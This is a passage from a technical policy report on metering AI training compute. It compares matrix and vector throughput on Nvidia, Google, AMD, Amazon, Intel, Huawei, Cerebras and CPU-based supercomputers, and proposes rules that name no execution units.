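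A program could in principle encode a calculation in that distance, but it would get only about one useful number per ray. Nvidia advertised about 10 billion rays per second for its top ray-tracing card in 2018. Even a card ten times as fast would produce 100 billion numbers per second, less than 0.1% of the RTX 4090's matrix rate.

NVIDIA says the B300 also has engines that decode video and JPEG images, and another that decompresses data at 800 gigabytes per second. These engines accept only compressed data in set formats, so they can't multiply a model's inputs by its weights.

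This list may be incomplete, because no complete documentation of the functional units in Nvidia's GPUs exists, according to lecture slides from Louisiana State University (LSU, 2021). An undocumented circuit would matter only if it could multiply any numbers a program gives it, nearly as fast as the general-purpose cores can.

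## Does the answer change for chips that are not Nvidia GPUs?

A meter that covers only the matrix units would miss less on Google's newest chips than on an H100, and probably less on Amazon's and Intel's too. It would miss more on AMD's older accelerators. It would count nothing on a Cerebras wafer, which has no separate matrix units.

### Google's TPUs

Google trained Gemini models on its TPU v5p, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Each v5p has two large cores, which Google calls TensorCores. Each TensorCore is a complete processor with four matrix units, a vector unit and a scalar unit (Google Cloud, *TPU v5p*), whereas Nvidia's tensor core is only a matrix unit. The matrix units are grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbors, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. The vector unit does the work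 of Nvidia's general-purpose cores.

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, gives enough detail to work out the throughput ratio, r. In one clock cycle, one core performs:

- Matrix units: 4 × 128 × 128 multiply-accumulates, or 131,072 operations
- Vector unit: 8 × 128 positions with 4 arithmetic circuits each, or 4,096 operations

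The TPU v5p's peak matrix throughput is 32 times its peak vector throughput. The *All About Rooflines* chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* lists the v5p's vector unit at roughly 7 trillion FLOP/s. That figure fits one core, not the whole chip, since 4,096 circuits at about 1.75 GHz perform 7.2 trillion operations per second. Dividing the whole chip's matrix peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s by 7 trillion would therefore give about twice the correct ratio.

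This calculation counts one operation per cycle for each vector circuit, while the H100's ratio of 15 counts a multiply-add as two. Counting it as two makes sense for a matrix product, which consists almost entirely of multiply-adds, and Hanindhito and John measured 64 trillion FLOP/s out of a possible 67 trillion on the H100's general-purpose cores. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* puts the H100's ratio at about 30 without multiply-adds and calls the doubled rate "basically never achievable", which may be fair for most vector code. If the v5p's vector unit can also multiply and add in one step, the v5p's ratio is 16, about the same as the H100's. Otherwise it is 32, and a three-week run would take nearly two years on the vector units.

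The ratio for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, is less certain. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists its peak BF16 matrix throughput as 2,307 trillion FLOP/s, five times the v5p's. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimates the ratio at about 128, which implies only 18 trillion FLOP/s of vector arithmetic. But *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the vector registers grew from 8 × 128 to 16 × 256. If the arithmetic circuits grew to match, the vector units would be about four times as fast as the v5p's at the same clock speed, and the ratio would be about 40, or 20 with multiply-adds. Estimates for the older TPU v4 also disagree, with *Systolic Linear Attention* giving 86 and the textbook's circuit counts giving 64.

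An inspector could settle such questions by measurement. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes a test of the TPU v5e's vector unit that loads an array of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers and performs a chosen number of additions or multiplications on each. The running time stays constant while the operations are few, because the chip is waiting for memory, and then rises linearly as more are added. The slope of that rise gives the vector unit's speed. If 100 extra additions per number lengthened the run by 0.28 milliseconds, the unit would have performed 1.68 billion additions in that time, or 6 trillion per second.

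Google's current training chip, the TPU 8t, may have a lower matrix-to-vector ratio than Ironwood in 16-bit arithmetic. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes "more balanced" scaling of the vector unit, so that softmax and similar work can overlap better with matrix products, but it doesn't give a vector rate. The chip also adds 4-bit arithmetic at double the matrix rate, which raises the ratio for developers who can train in 4 bits.

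TPUs leave little vector capacity idle for rerouted work. One instruction stream controls the matrix and vector units in a TensorCore, so they can work in the same cycle, but attention keeps the vector unit busy. According to *FlyWheel* (2026), which describes a set of TPU attention kernels, speeding up the matrix products alone may barely shorten a kernel. TPUs also tend to run at higher utilization than Nvidia GPUs, so moving work off the matrix units loses more throughput. The textbook reports that TPUs can reach about 95% of their peak in normal use, compared with 80% to 85% for the H100 and B200.

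The single instruction stream should also make metering easier. A scalar core fetches instructions for the matrix and vector units, so a counter there could record both. The counter would miss the SparseCores, which have their own controllers.

### SparseCores

A SparseCore fetches scattered entries from large tables, such as the lists of numbers that represent words or products. OpenXLA, the project behind Google's TPU compiler, describes each SparseCore as 16 small processors. On the v5p, each processor works on 8 numbers at a time, so the chip's four SparseCores work on 512. If they run at the main cores' clock speed, they can perform 0.9 trillion operations per second, or 1.8 trillion if each is a multiply-add, which counts as two. That is at most 0.4% of the chip's peak for matrix operations.

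Google reports in its paper on its training supercomputers that Ironwood's SparseCores are more general-purpose than earlier ones and 2.4 times as fast as the v5p's. *SparseCore Kernel Writing*, a guide from JAX, Google's numerical computing library, explains how to write custom code for them. SparseCores could therefore do some training arithmetic, but even at 2.4 times the v5p's rate they would add less than 0.2% to Ironwood's peak matrix throughput. A meter could ignore them unless a later version becomes many times faster.

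### Trainium, Gaudi and Ascend

Each core in Amazon's Trainium has four engines. The tensor engine multiplies matrices, the vector engine combines and sums lists of numbers, and the scalar engine applies functions such as exponentials to one number at a time. A programmable engine, made of eight small vector processors, handles operations that don't suit the others. Commonly quoted peaks for a Trainium2 core are about 80 trillion FLOP/s for the tensor engine in BF16 and about 1 trillion each for the vector and scalar engines. The tensor engine's peak is therefore about 80 times the vector engine's and about 40 times that of the vector and scalar engines combined.

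Intel's Gaudi has a similar division between large matrix engines and programmable vector processors. XPU.pub, an analyst's blog, notes its passing resemblance to the TPU. Published figures for Gaudi 3 are 1,835 trillion FLOP/s for its matrix engines and about 29 trillion for its vector processors, both in BF16. By these figures, the matrix engines are 64 times as fast as the vector processors, or about 128 times as fast if the vector processors work in 32 bits.

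Huawei's Ascend chips use cube units, which multiply two 16 × 16 matrices in one cycle, performing 8,192 operations. On the Ascend 910B, the cube and vector units sit in separate cores, with two vector cores for each cube core. If each vector core performs a multiply-add on 128 16-bit numbers per cycle, the pair performs 512 operations, and the ratio of cube to vector operations is 16. If the vector cores use 32-bit numbers instead, the ratio is 32. Both ratios are about twice the H100's. Huawei has said that its newer Ascend 950 devotes a larger proportion of the chip to vector units, which would lower the ratio.

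The figures for these three companies' chips need checking against current datasheets before a regulator uses them to set a margin. But the gap for Trainium and Gaudi is so wide that a matrix-only meter would be tighter on them than on an H100 even if the figures were off by a factor of two.

### AMD Instinct

AMD's Instinct accelerators are GPUs built from compute units, which resemble Nvidia's multiprocessors. *Characterizing the Performance, Power Efficiency, and Programmability of AMD Matrix Cores* (Schieffer, Medeiros and colleagues, 2024) tested the MI250X, an older chip that powers the Frontier supercomputer. Each of its compute units has four matrix cores and four 16-lane vector units.

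A matrix core takes 32 cycles to multiply two 16 × 16 matrices of FP16 numbers, which is 8,192 operations. That comes to 256 operations per cycle, or 1,024 for the four matrix cores together. The 64 vector lanes each perform one multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, for a total of 128, so r = 1,024 / 128 = 8. The chip can also pack two 32-bit operations into one vector instruction, which lowers r to 4.

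The power limit might not protect a matrix-only meter on the MI250X as it does on an H100. Its matrix cores drew 319 of a permitted 560 watts at their highest measured 16-bit throughput. That test kept its numbers in registers, and real training would use more power to move data, but there would probably be some power left for the vector units to work at the same time. With perfect overlap, the vector units could do an eighth of the matrix arithmetic without slowing the run, or a quarter with packed instructions.

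Ordinary AMD software has also bypassed the matrix cores. Schieffer and colleagues tested several routines in rocBLAS, AMD's standard library for matrix products. For most formats, the matrix cores performed more than 99% of the arithmetic once the matrices had more than 256 rows and columns. But one routine, which used FP16 for its inputs, calculations and results, ran entirely on the vector units. This may be because the matrix cores can only produce FP32 results when given FP16 inputs. Routines that took FP16 inputs but calculated in FP32 used the matrix cores for all but the smallest matrices, and ran 2.3 to 7.5 times as fast as the all-FP16 routine. Later versions of the library may behave differently, but in the tested version, a meter that covered only the matrix cores would have recorded nothing for a product calculated entirely in FP16, even though the user had not tried to avoid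 it.

The gap between matrix and vector throughput is wider on newer AMD chips. AMD's published peaks for the MI300X are 1,307 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix work and 163 trillion for 32-bit vector work with packing, a ratio of 8. The MI355X roughly doubles the matrix rate but leaves the vector rate about the same.

The table compares the chips for 16-bit matrix work. The low end of each range assumes the vector hardware can use its fastest suitable instructions, such as packed operations or multiply-adds. Ironwood's range also reflects uncertainty about its vector circuits.

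| Chip | Estimated r | Matrix-only meter compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 7.4–15 | — |
| Google TPU v5p | 16–32 | About as tight, or tighter |
| Google Ironwood | 20–128 | Tighter |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 40–80 | Much tighter |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 64–128 | Much tighter |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 16–32 | Tighter |
| AMD MI250X | 4–8 | Looser |
| AMD MI300X | 8–16 | About the same |
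| AMD MI355X | 16–32 | Tighter |

### What AMD's counters record

AMD's profiling tools already count matrix and vector arithmetic separately. Schieffer and colleagues used these counters to find out which hardware each library routine had used. For 64-bit arithmetic, their formula is:

total FLOP = 512 × M + 64 × (A + P) + 128 × F.

M is the reading of the matrix counter, which goes up by one for every 512 operations. A, P and F are the numbers of vector addition, multiplication and fused multiply-add instructions. AMD's GPUs run threads in groups of 64, so each addition or multiplication instruction counts as 64 operations and each fused multiply-add as 128. Similar formulas work for the other floating-point formats.

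The vector part counts all 64 threads as doing useful work, which isn't always true. When a program branches, the hardware runs each path in turn and switches off the threads that didn't take it. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* explains that the counters still record the full amount, even if every thread is off.

Suppose 16 threads take one path and 48 take the other, and each path contains one multiply-add. The true total is 2 × 16 + 2 × 48 = 128 operations. The counters record 128 for each path, or 256 in all. If only one thread is active during a multiply-add, they record 128 operations instead of 2.

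This overcount is mostly harmless for a compute meter. The reading is still an upper limit, and ordinary training does so little arithmetic outside matrix products (about 0.2% in Ivanov and colleagues' BERT layer) that doubling it would hardly change the total. The overcount could matter more for a scientific program with many branches, whose owner would need records to show that the chip had done less arithmetic than the meter reported.

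AMD's profiler handles packed instructions in a way that is more serious because it causes an undercount. A packed addition adds two pairs of numbers in each thread, but the profiler counts it as one addition. A developer who moved matrix products to the vector units would want to use packed instructions because they are faster, and the profiler would count only half of that work. A meter could count packed instructions separately or double every vector reading. Doubling would add little to the measured total for an honest training run.

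Integer arithmetic needs a similar correction. AMD's tool counts each integer instruction as one operation whatever it does, so an integer multiply-add counts as one instead of two. This undercount would matter under California's threshold, which includes integer operations.

The AMD counters also show that chips divide arithmetic differently. AMD counts exponential and square-root instructions separately, but assigns them to the same vector pipeline as additions, integer arithmetic and address calculations. A requirement to meter the "special-function unit" would therefore name a unit with no obvious counterpart in AMD's list of pipelines.

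### Chips without a familiar matrix unit

Cerebras builds a single processor from an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory but without a large matrix unit like Nvidia's. The wafer spreads a matrix product across the cores, each of which multiplies and adds a few numbers at a time. The same arithmetic circuits also handle activation functions and parameter updates.

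On this hardware, "cover the matrix unit" therefore has to mean covering whatever performs matrix products, which is every core. The wafer has no separate matrix circuitry, so a meter that covered only such a block could read zero throughout a training run. Covering every core also leaves no faster unit that a developer could avoid to evade the meter. The cores can skip multiplications by zero, so the meter would need a fixed rule for these, as it does for Nvidia's sparse mode.

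The Korean company FuriosaAI builds its RNGD chip around tensor contractions instead of ordinary matrix products. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and a contraction multiplies two tensors and sums over dimensions they share. A matrix product is the simplest common case, with one shared dimension. If one tensor has dimensions 8 × 16 × 32 and the other 16 × 32 × 64, contracting the two shared dimensions gives an 8 × 64 result. Each of its 512 entries takes 16 × 32 multiply-accumulates. Counting each multiply and each add as one operation, the contraction takes 2 × 8 × 64 × 16 × 32, or about 524,000 operations.

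Rearranging the same numbers into an 8 × 512 matrix and a 512 × 64 matrix would give the same result and the same operation count. The contraction hardware may move less data, which can make it faster or more efficient, but it does the same number of multiply-accumulates. One contraction may replace many matrix instructions, so a meter that counted instructions would have trouble comparing the RNGD with a GPU, but a meter on the multipliers would not. FuriosaAI sells the RNGD for running trained models, so the immediate risk is small, but a training chip could use the same design.

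### A rule that names no units

Names of execution units are a poor basis for a legal rule. "Tensor core" means a matrix unit at Nvidia and a whole processor at Google, while Intel calls Gaudi's vector processors "tensor processor cores". A rule that covered only "tensor cores" could count the matrix work on an H100, everything outside the SparseCores on a TPU, and only a small part of the arithmetic on a Gaudi.

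Even for the same chip, sources count the units differently. The textbook's GPU chapter counts eight vector units on a TPU v5p, while Google Cloud's description implies two. JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference* lists no SparseCores for the TPU v4, but OpenXLA lists four. On the TPU 8i, Google's current chip for serving models and post-training, a new "Collectives Acceleration Engine" replaces the SparseCores. Gupta and Mugazambi also list an "LLM Decoder Engine" on the 8t without explaining what it does. A treaty that lists units by name could be out of date within one product generation.

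The rule could instead describe the work that the meter must count, which is multiplications and additions on numbers that a program chooses, in any number format and anywhere on the chip. A manufacturer could leave circuits uncounted only if their combined peak was below a fixed share of the chip's matrix peak. For Cerebras, the limit would be a share of the chip's total peak.

With a 5% limit, for example, a meter could leave out the vector processors on a Gaudi 3, since they reach less than 2% of the matrix peak. On an H100, it would have to count the general-purpose cores, which reach 7% to 14%. A v5p would be borderline at 3% to 6%, so someone would have to measure its vector unit. The meter would have to count all of the cores on a Cerebras chip. It would also have to count the contraction hardware on a FuriosaAI chip, whether or not that hardware is classed as a matrix unit.

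The rule would have to specify the number format for the comparison. On a B200, the general-purpose cores reach about 3% of the 16-bit matrix peak but less than 1% of the 4-bit peak. If the format were left open, a manufacturer could pass the test by adding a faster 4-bit mode while the uncounted cores did as much arithmetic as before. A 16-bit comparison would prevent this. A limit in operations per second would also work, but it would need to change as chips became faster.

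Inspectors could check the manufacturer's figures with tests like the one for the v5e's vector unit, but only for circuits that software can reach. For the rest, they would need the chip's design documents. Each approved chip would still need a list of its execution units, giving each unit's peak rate and whether the meter covers it. That list can go in a technical file that engineers update for every new chip, while the law refers only to operations and capacity.

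## Could attached CPUs, network processors or memory do the work?

A meter on an accelerator can't count arithmetic done on other chips. In an ordinary H100 server, the central processing units (CPUs) could add about 3% to the accelerators' peak throughput, and the network hardware and memory would add less than 1%. CPUs matter much more in very large numbers. China's LineShine, which ranks first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, runs entirely on CPUs. At the speed it has reached in training, it could perform 10^25 operations in about 75 days.

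### Host CPUs

Every AI server has CPUs that load data and start programs on the accelerators. Some of these CPUs now have their own matrix units. *Why Matrix Processing* (NHR PerfLab Seminar, 2025) lists IBM's POWER10 and Intel's Sapphire Rapids among them.

Intel calls its version Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). One AMX instruction multiplies a 16 × 32 block of BF16 numbers by a 32 × 16 block, which takes 16,384 operations. A core needs 16 cycles for this, so it performs 1,024 operations per cycle, compared with 64 for 32-bit multiply-adds on its vector units. Nvidia's own H100 servers have two Intel Xeon processors with 56 cores each. At their base speed of 2 GHz, each Xeon peaks at about 115 trillion FLOP/s.

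Nvidia's CPUs rely on vector units instead. ServeTheHome lists 72 cores for Grace, with four 128-bit vector units per core. Nvidia lists 88 cores for the newer Vera, with six units per core. On designs like these, one 16-bit matrix instruction performs 32 operations. If every unit completes one instruction per cycle at 3 GHz, Grace reaches about 28 trillion FLOP/s and Vera about 51 trillion.

The table compares these CPUs with the accelerators they serve, in trillions of 16-bit FLOP/s. The Vera row uses the B200's speed for its two GPUs, which are faster, so it overstates the CPU's share.

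| Server | Accelerators | CPUs | CPU share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, two 56-core Xeons | 7,912 | 229 | 2.8% |
| 8 B200s, two 128-core Xeons | 18,000 | 524 | 2.8% |
| 8 H20s, two 56-core Xeons | 1,184 | 229 | 16% |
| 2 GPUs and one Grace (GB200) | 5,000 | 28 | 0.6% |
| 2 GPUs and one Vera | 5,000 | 51 | 1.0% |

For most servers, an auditor could account for the CPUs by adding a small allowance to the total. If the H100s ran at 25% utilization, adding the CPUs' full capacity would raise the total by about 12%. The H20 is again the exception, because its matrix units are so slow that the same two Xeons would add 77%. An auditor of H20 servers would need other evidence of what the CPUs were doing.

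Hiding work on CPUs would also take more energy and money than running it on an accelerator. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare Nvidia's B300 with top Intel and AMD processors from 2025. The B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the CPUs and costs almost five times as much, but a 128-core Xeon at 2 GHz has about a tenth of the B300's 16-bit throughput. Per unit of peak throughput, the CPU therefore draws roughly three to five times as much power and costs about twice as much to buy.

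Some developers already move part of training to the CPU, usually the parameter update, because the values it needs take up a lot of memory. *SuperOffload* (2025) covers this practice on "superchips", which join a CPU to a GPU. An update takes perhaps 15 operations per parameter. With four million tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take 24 million operations per parameter, so moving the update hides less than a millionth of the arithmetic.

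### Splitting a matrix product with the CPU

Work sent from an accelerator to a CPU has to cross the link between them. An H100 usually connects to its host through PCIe Gen5, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives the same figure for a Chinese supercomputer with GPU-type accelerators.

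Take the earlier example of 4,096 tokens passing through an 8,192 × 8,192 layer, which requires about 550 billion operations. At peak speed, an H100 needs 0.56 milliseconds. One-eighth of the server's CPU throughput is 29 trillion FLOP/s, so the CPU could take about 1/32 of the product, or 17 billion operations, and finish in 0.60 milliseconds. The developer can divide the product in two ways:

- **By columns.** The CPU calculates 256 of the 8,192 output columns. Each column depends on every token's full input, so the accelerator has to send all 4,096 × 8,192 numbers, or 67 MB at 16 bits each. This takes 1.05 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as the H100 needs for the entire product.
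- **By tokens.** The CPU processes 128 of the 4,096 tokens. Their inputs take up only 2 MB, as do the results, so each transfer takes 0.03 milliseconds. But the CPU needs the whole weight matrix, and sending its 134 MB takes 2.1 milliseconds.

The CPU can keep its copy of the weights until they change at the end of the training step. If 50 small batches pass through the layer in each step, the time spent sending the weights falls to 0.04 milliseconds per batch, so the link hardly slows the work.

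The second split works because the CPU reuses the weights many times. NHR PerfLab Seminar derives the general rule that multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations but only 4N² loads and stores, so each number moved supports about N/2 operations. A slow link is enough if the program sends data in large pieces and keeps what it can for reuse.

Link speed is therefore a poor reason to ignore a CPU, whose own throughput is the firmer limit on the work it can do. Link speed matters even less for Grace and Vera, whose links to the GPU carry 900 GB/s and 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. At Grace's 450 GB/s each way, even the wasteful column split would need only 0.15 milliseconds to send its inputs.

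### Switches and network cards

Accelerators that train copies of a model on different text have to add up their gradients at every step. With in-network reduction, the network switches do the adding. For example, if four GPUs calculate gradients of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for the same parameter, they ordinarily pass partial sums to one another until each has the total. With in-network reduction, each GPU sends its number to the switch, which adds the numbers and returns 0.8 to all four GPUs. This roughly halves the data each GPU has to send. Nvidia's network hardware can do this. The network of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku can also take over reductions, according to *Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025).

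Summing gradients takes very little arithmetic. With P parameters and N copies of the model, it takes (N − 1) × P additions per step. If each copy processes b tokens in that step, the training arithmetic is 6 × P × N × b. The ratio of the first to the second is about

1 ÷ (6 × b).

With 4,096 tokens per copy, that is 0.004%, however large the model is and however many copies there are.

The switches couldn't do much more computation than they do now. Nvidia has advertised 400 billion 32-bit FLOP/s for each of the four switch chips in an H100 server, which together come to 0.02% of the GPUs' peak matrix rate. For the GB200, it advertised 3.6 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s per switch chip. A rack has 18 of these chips and 72 GPUs, so the switches reach 65 trillion FLOP/s, while the GPUs reach 180,000 trillion even in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its Quantum-X800 switch, which connects servers, at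 14.4 trillion FLOP/s across 144 ports. These are marketing figures, but a meter could ignore the switches even if the real rates were ten times higher. The switches also only combine incoming numbers, for example by adding them or finding the largest, so they can't multiply inputs by weights.

Some network cards contain processors that can run any program. Nvidia's BlueField-3 has 16 small Arm cores, which can reach roughly 0.5 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, less than 0.1% of an H100's matrix peak. The newer BlueField-4 has 64 cores derived from Grace and would reach about 25 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, estimated by the method used for Grace above. One such card for every four GPUs as fast as the B200 would add about 0.25% to the GPUs' combined peak.

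A chip-level meter can safely leave out network processors, although their security matters if a regulator adopts Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of running compliance checks on the network card. However, Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a few Nvidia products put a GPU and a network processor on the same card, so "the accelerator" could mean the GPU alone or both.

### Arithmetic inside memory

Processing-in-memory puts small arithmetic circuits next to the cells that store data, so numbers don't have to travel to the main chip. Samsung announced a version of high-bandwidth memory with such circuits in 2021 and gave its speed as 1.2 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per stack. SK hynix followed in 2022 with a graphics memory chip that it rated at 1 trillion FLOP/s. Both companies promoted the technology mainly for running trained models. The H100, the B200 and Google's TPUs use ordinary high-bandwidth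 memory.

If all eight of a B200's memory stacks had Samsung's processing-in-memory circuits, the circuits would add 9.6 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.4% of the chip's matrix peak. They would also suit training badly. Processing-in-memory is most useful when a program uses each number it reads only once or twice, as when a model generates text for one user. In training, a matrix unit can use a number thousands of times after reading it, so computing close to the memory saves much less.

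Future memory could be harder to rule out, because newer stacks sit on a separate logic chip that large customers can have customized, and a designer could put bigger arithmetic circuits there. A meter on the main die wouldn't measure their work. A rule that covers arithmetic "anywhere on the chip" should therefore cover it "anywhere in the package", which includes the memory stacks and the chips beneath them.

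### Fugaku-LLM

Fugaku-LLM is good evidence that developers can train a real language model without matrix units. Researchers from Tokyo Institute of Technology, Fujitsu, the research institute RIKEN and several other organizations trained it on Fugaku, which has 158,976 Fujitsu A64FX CPUs and no GPUs. According to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), the model has 13 billion parameters, and the team trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of the machine's nodes, each with one CPU. They did this partly because of a worldwide shortage of GPUs.

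The A64FX does its arithmetic on 512-bit vector units. In its faster mode, it peaks at 6.76 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 13.5 trillion with 16-bit ones, according to *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021). Even the 16-bit figure is about a seventieth of an H100's peak for matrix operations.

Ordinary training software ran badly on these CPUs. The team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a standard program for training on many GPUs, and rewrote the routines for matrix multiplication and communication. Matrix multiplication became six times as fast and communication three times as fast. The project's slides, MEXT's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), report that the model code reached 10% of theoretical peak when the work began in May 2023 and 25% by that September, against a target of 50%.

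By the usual rule, the run took

6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10^22 operations.

Tokyo Tech's Japanese announcement, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), gives about 400 billion tokens, which would make the total 3.1 × 10^22. Either way, the total is 0.3% of the EU threshold.

The 13,824 CPUs have a combined 32-bit peak of 93 quadrillion FLOP/s. At 25% utilization, they would need about 15 days to train Fugaku-LLM and 13.6 years to perform 10^25 operations. All of Fugaku would need about 14 months for 10^25 operations. The project's slides give a consistent estimate of 328 days at peak speed for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, multiplied by four to allow for real performance.

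The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) notes that the run used only 8.7% of the machine and suggests that the whole machine could train a model with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both numbers are about 11.5 times Fugaku-LLM's, so the larger run would need more than 130 times the arithmetic on only 11.5 times the hardware. It would take close to six months at 25% utilization, and its 3.9 × 10^24 operations would still be well below the EU threshold.

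### LineShine

LineShine is far more capable than Fugaku because its CPU cores have matrix instructions. Each of its LX2 processors has 304 Arm cores. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a peak of 240 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 per processor. That is about a quarter of an H100's matrix peak, but well above the 148 trillion usually quoted for the H20.

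Zhang and colleagues used 40,960 of these CPUs to train a 6.3-billion-parameter model that compresses satellite images. They sustained 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 15.7% of peak. About 3,100 H100s at 50% utilization would match this. At that rate, LineShine would reach 10^25 operations in 75 days and 10^26 in about two years.

A second team trained a model of atomic forces on the same machine in 32-bit arithmetic. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* reports a sustained 1.03 quintillion FLOP/s, including start-up time. A supercomputer with about 45,000 GPU-type accelerators reached 0.76 quintillion on the same task. The comparison favors the CPUs, because those accelerators are seven times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. The measurement also covered only 1,000 training steps, while a run of several months would lose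 time to hardware failures.

Both speeds were hard to reach. The second team reserved five of every 38 cores for communication and one for the operating system. Its optimizations made training up to five times as fast on LineShine but at most 2.9 times as fast on the GPU-type machine, which suggests that existing software suits CPUs less well than GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also say that standard training software is poorly matched to CPUs, and that fast memory slows sharply when a core accesses data stored near another group of cores.

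Training this way would also use much more energy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists the machine's power draw as 42.2 megawatts. Over 75 days, it would use 76 gigawatt-hours, nearly 20 times the 3.9 gigawatt-hours estimated earlier for H100s running on their matrix units. The true gap is smaller, because the H100 estimate leaves out the rest of the data center. A government determined to train a model might accept the extra energy use anyway.

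A treaty that required meters only in "accelerators" could miss the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. TOP500 describes it as a CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators, although each core has matrix instructions. A test based on performance would include it, because its LX2 processor peaks at 960 trillion INT8 operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a total processing performance of 7,680, well above the 4,800 limit in the US export rule. Installing a meter would still require local cooperation. According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen designed and built the system with the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners.

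### When a CPU fleet needs its own checks

To perform 10^25 operations in a year, a fleet of CPUs must sustain about 0.32 quintillion FLOP/s. The table shows how many CPUs that takes at LineShine's utilization and at 50%, which would require much better software. The peak speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of FLOP/s.

| CPU | Peak | Number needed at 15.7% utilization | Number needed at 50% utilization |
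|---|---|---|---|
| 128-core Xeon with AMX | 262 | 7,700 | 2,400 |
| LX2 | 240 | 8,400 | 2,600 |
| Vera | 51 | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Grace | 28 | 72,000 | 23,000 |
| A64FX | 13.5 | 150,000 | 47,000 |

A sensible rule would require separate checks on any connected group of CPUs with a combined 16-bit peak above about 0.6 quintillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilization, a group at that level could perform 10^25 operations in a year. For a threshold of 10^26, the level would be ten times higher. Fugaku, LineShine and China's newer Sunway supercomputer are all above the lower level. Sunway has 102,400 nodes, each with an FP16 peak of 55.3 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). At LineShine's utilization, it would need about 130 days to perform 10^25 operations.

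Public rankings won't reliably reveal such machines. LineShine had never appeared on the TOP500 list before it took first place in June 2026. Large cloud companies own many thousands of server CPUs, but most of those serve websites and databases over much slower networks than training needs. Each LineShine node, by contrast, has a 1.6-terabit-per-second connection. Inspectors looking for a training fleet could therefore start with purchases of fast network equipment for buildings that contain few accelerators.

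Smaller groups of CPUs matter when they are next to metered accelerators. Nvidia sells a rack with 256 Vera CPUs and no GPUs. By the estimate above, it would reach 13 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 7% of the matrix peak of a GB200 rack. A developer whose run was 5% over a limit could move the excess to racks like these, and the GPU meters would not record it. An inspector who reads the meters should also count the CPUs in the building.

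## What if models are trained without matrix multiplication?

Some language models replace matrix products with additions, bit shifts or running sums. So far they have done little to weaken a meter that covers only the matrix units, because most of their training arithmetic still runs on those units. They are a bigger problem for legal thresholds, because replacing a multiplication with something simpler can lower a model's operation count without making the model much worse.

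### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

A ternary model limits each weight in its linear layers to −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 2, −1 and 3, and the weights are 1, 0, −1 and −1. The chip can keep the first input, skip the second and subtract the other two, which gives 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −1.5. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products gives the same answer.

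Microsoft's BitNet made the idea popular. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a ternary model beat StableLM-3B, an ordinary model, on all five tests. Both were trained on 2 trillion tokens.

Training software keeps a more precise copy of every weight, because a single update is usually too small to turn a ternary weight from 0 into 1. It derives the ternary weights from this copy in each forward pass. BitNet divides each precise weight by the average magnitude, rounds the result, and limits it to between −1 and 1. If the precise weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, their average magnitude is 0.5, and the ternary weights are 1, 0, 1 and −1. An update that changes −0.1 to −0.12 leaves that ternary weight at 0, but the precise copy stores the change, and later updates can add to it.

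In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) show how much can depend on the precise copy. They fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B, a ternary model, on math word problems at a very low learning rate, and it answered 58.8% correctly under strict marking. The developer's export tool rounded the precise copy to 16 bits before producing the ternary weights. This rounding undid 96% of the weight changes from zero to nonzero, and the score fell to 0.8%. The exported model scored 47% under more lenient marking, and at the developer's recommended learning rate, the export made no detectable difference.

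Ternary weights remove only some of the multiplications in training. Of the usual six operations per parameter per token, the four that use the weights can become additions. The other two calculate the weight gradient by multiplying errors by inputs. Neither the errors nor the inputs are ternary, so a third of the usual arithmetic stays the same.

There is also little reason to run the additions separately on a GPU. A general-purpose core takes as long to do an addition as a combined multiplication and addition, and the matrix units can multiply by −1, 0 or 1 at full speed.

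### A "MatMul-free" model that used matrix units

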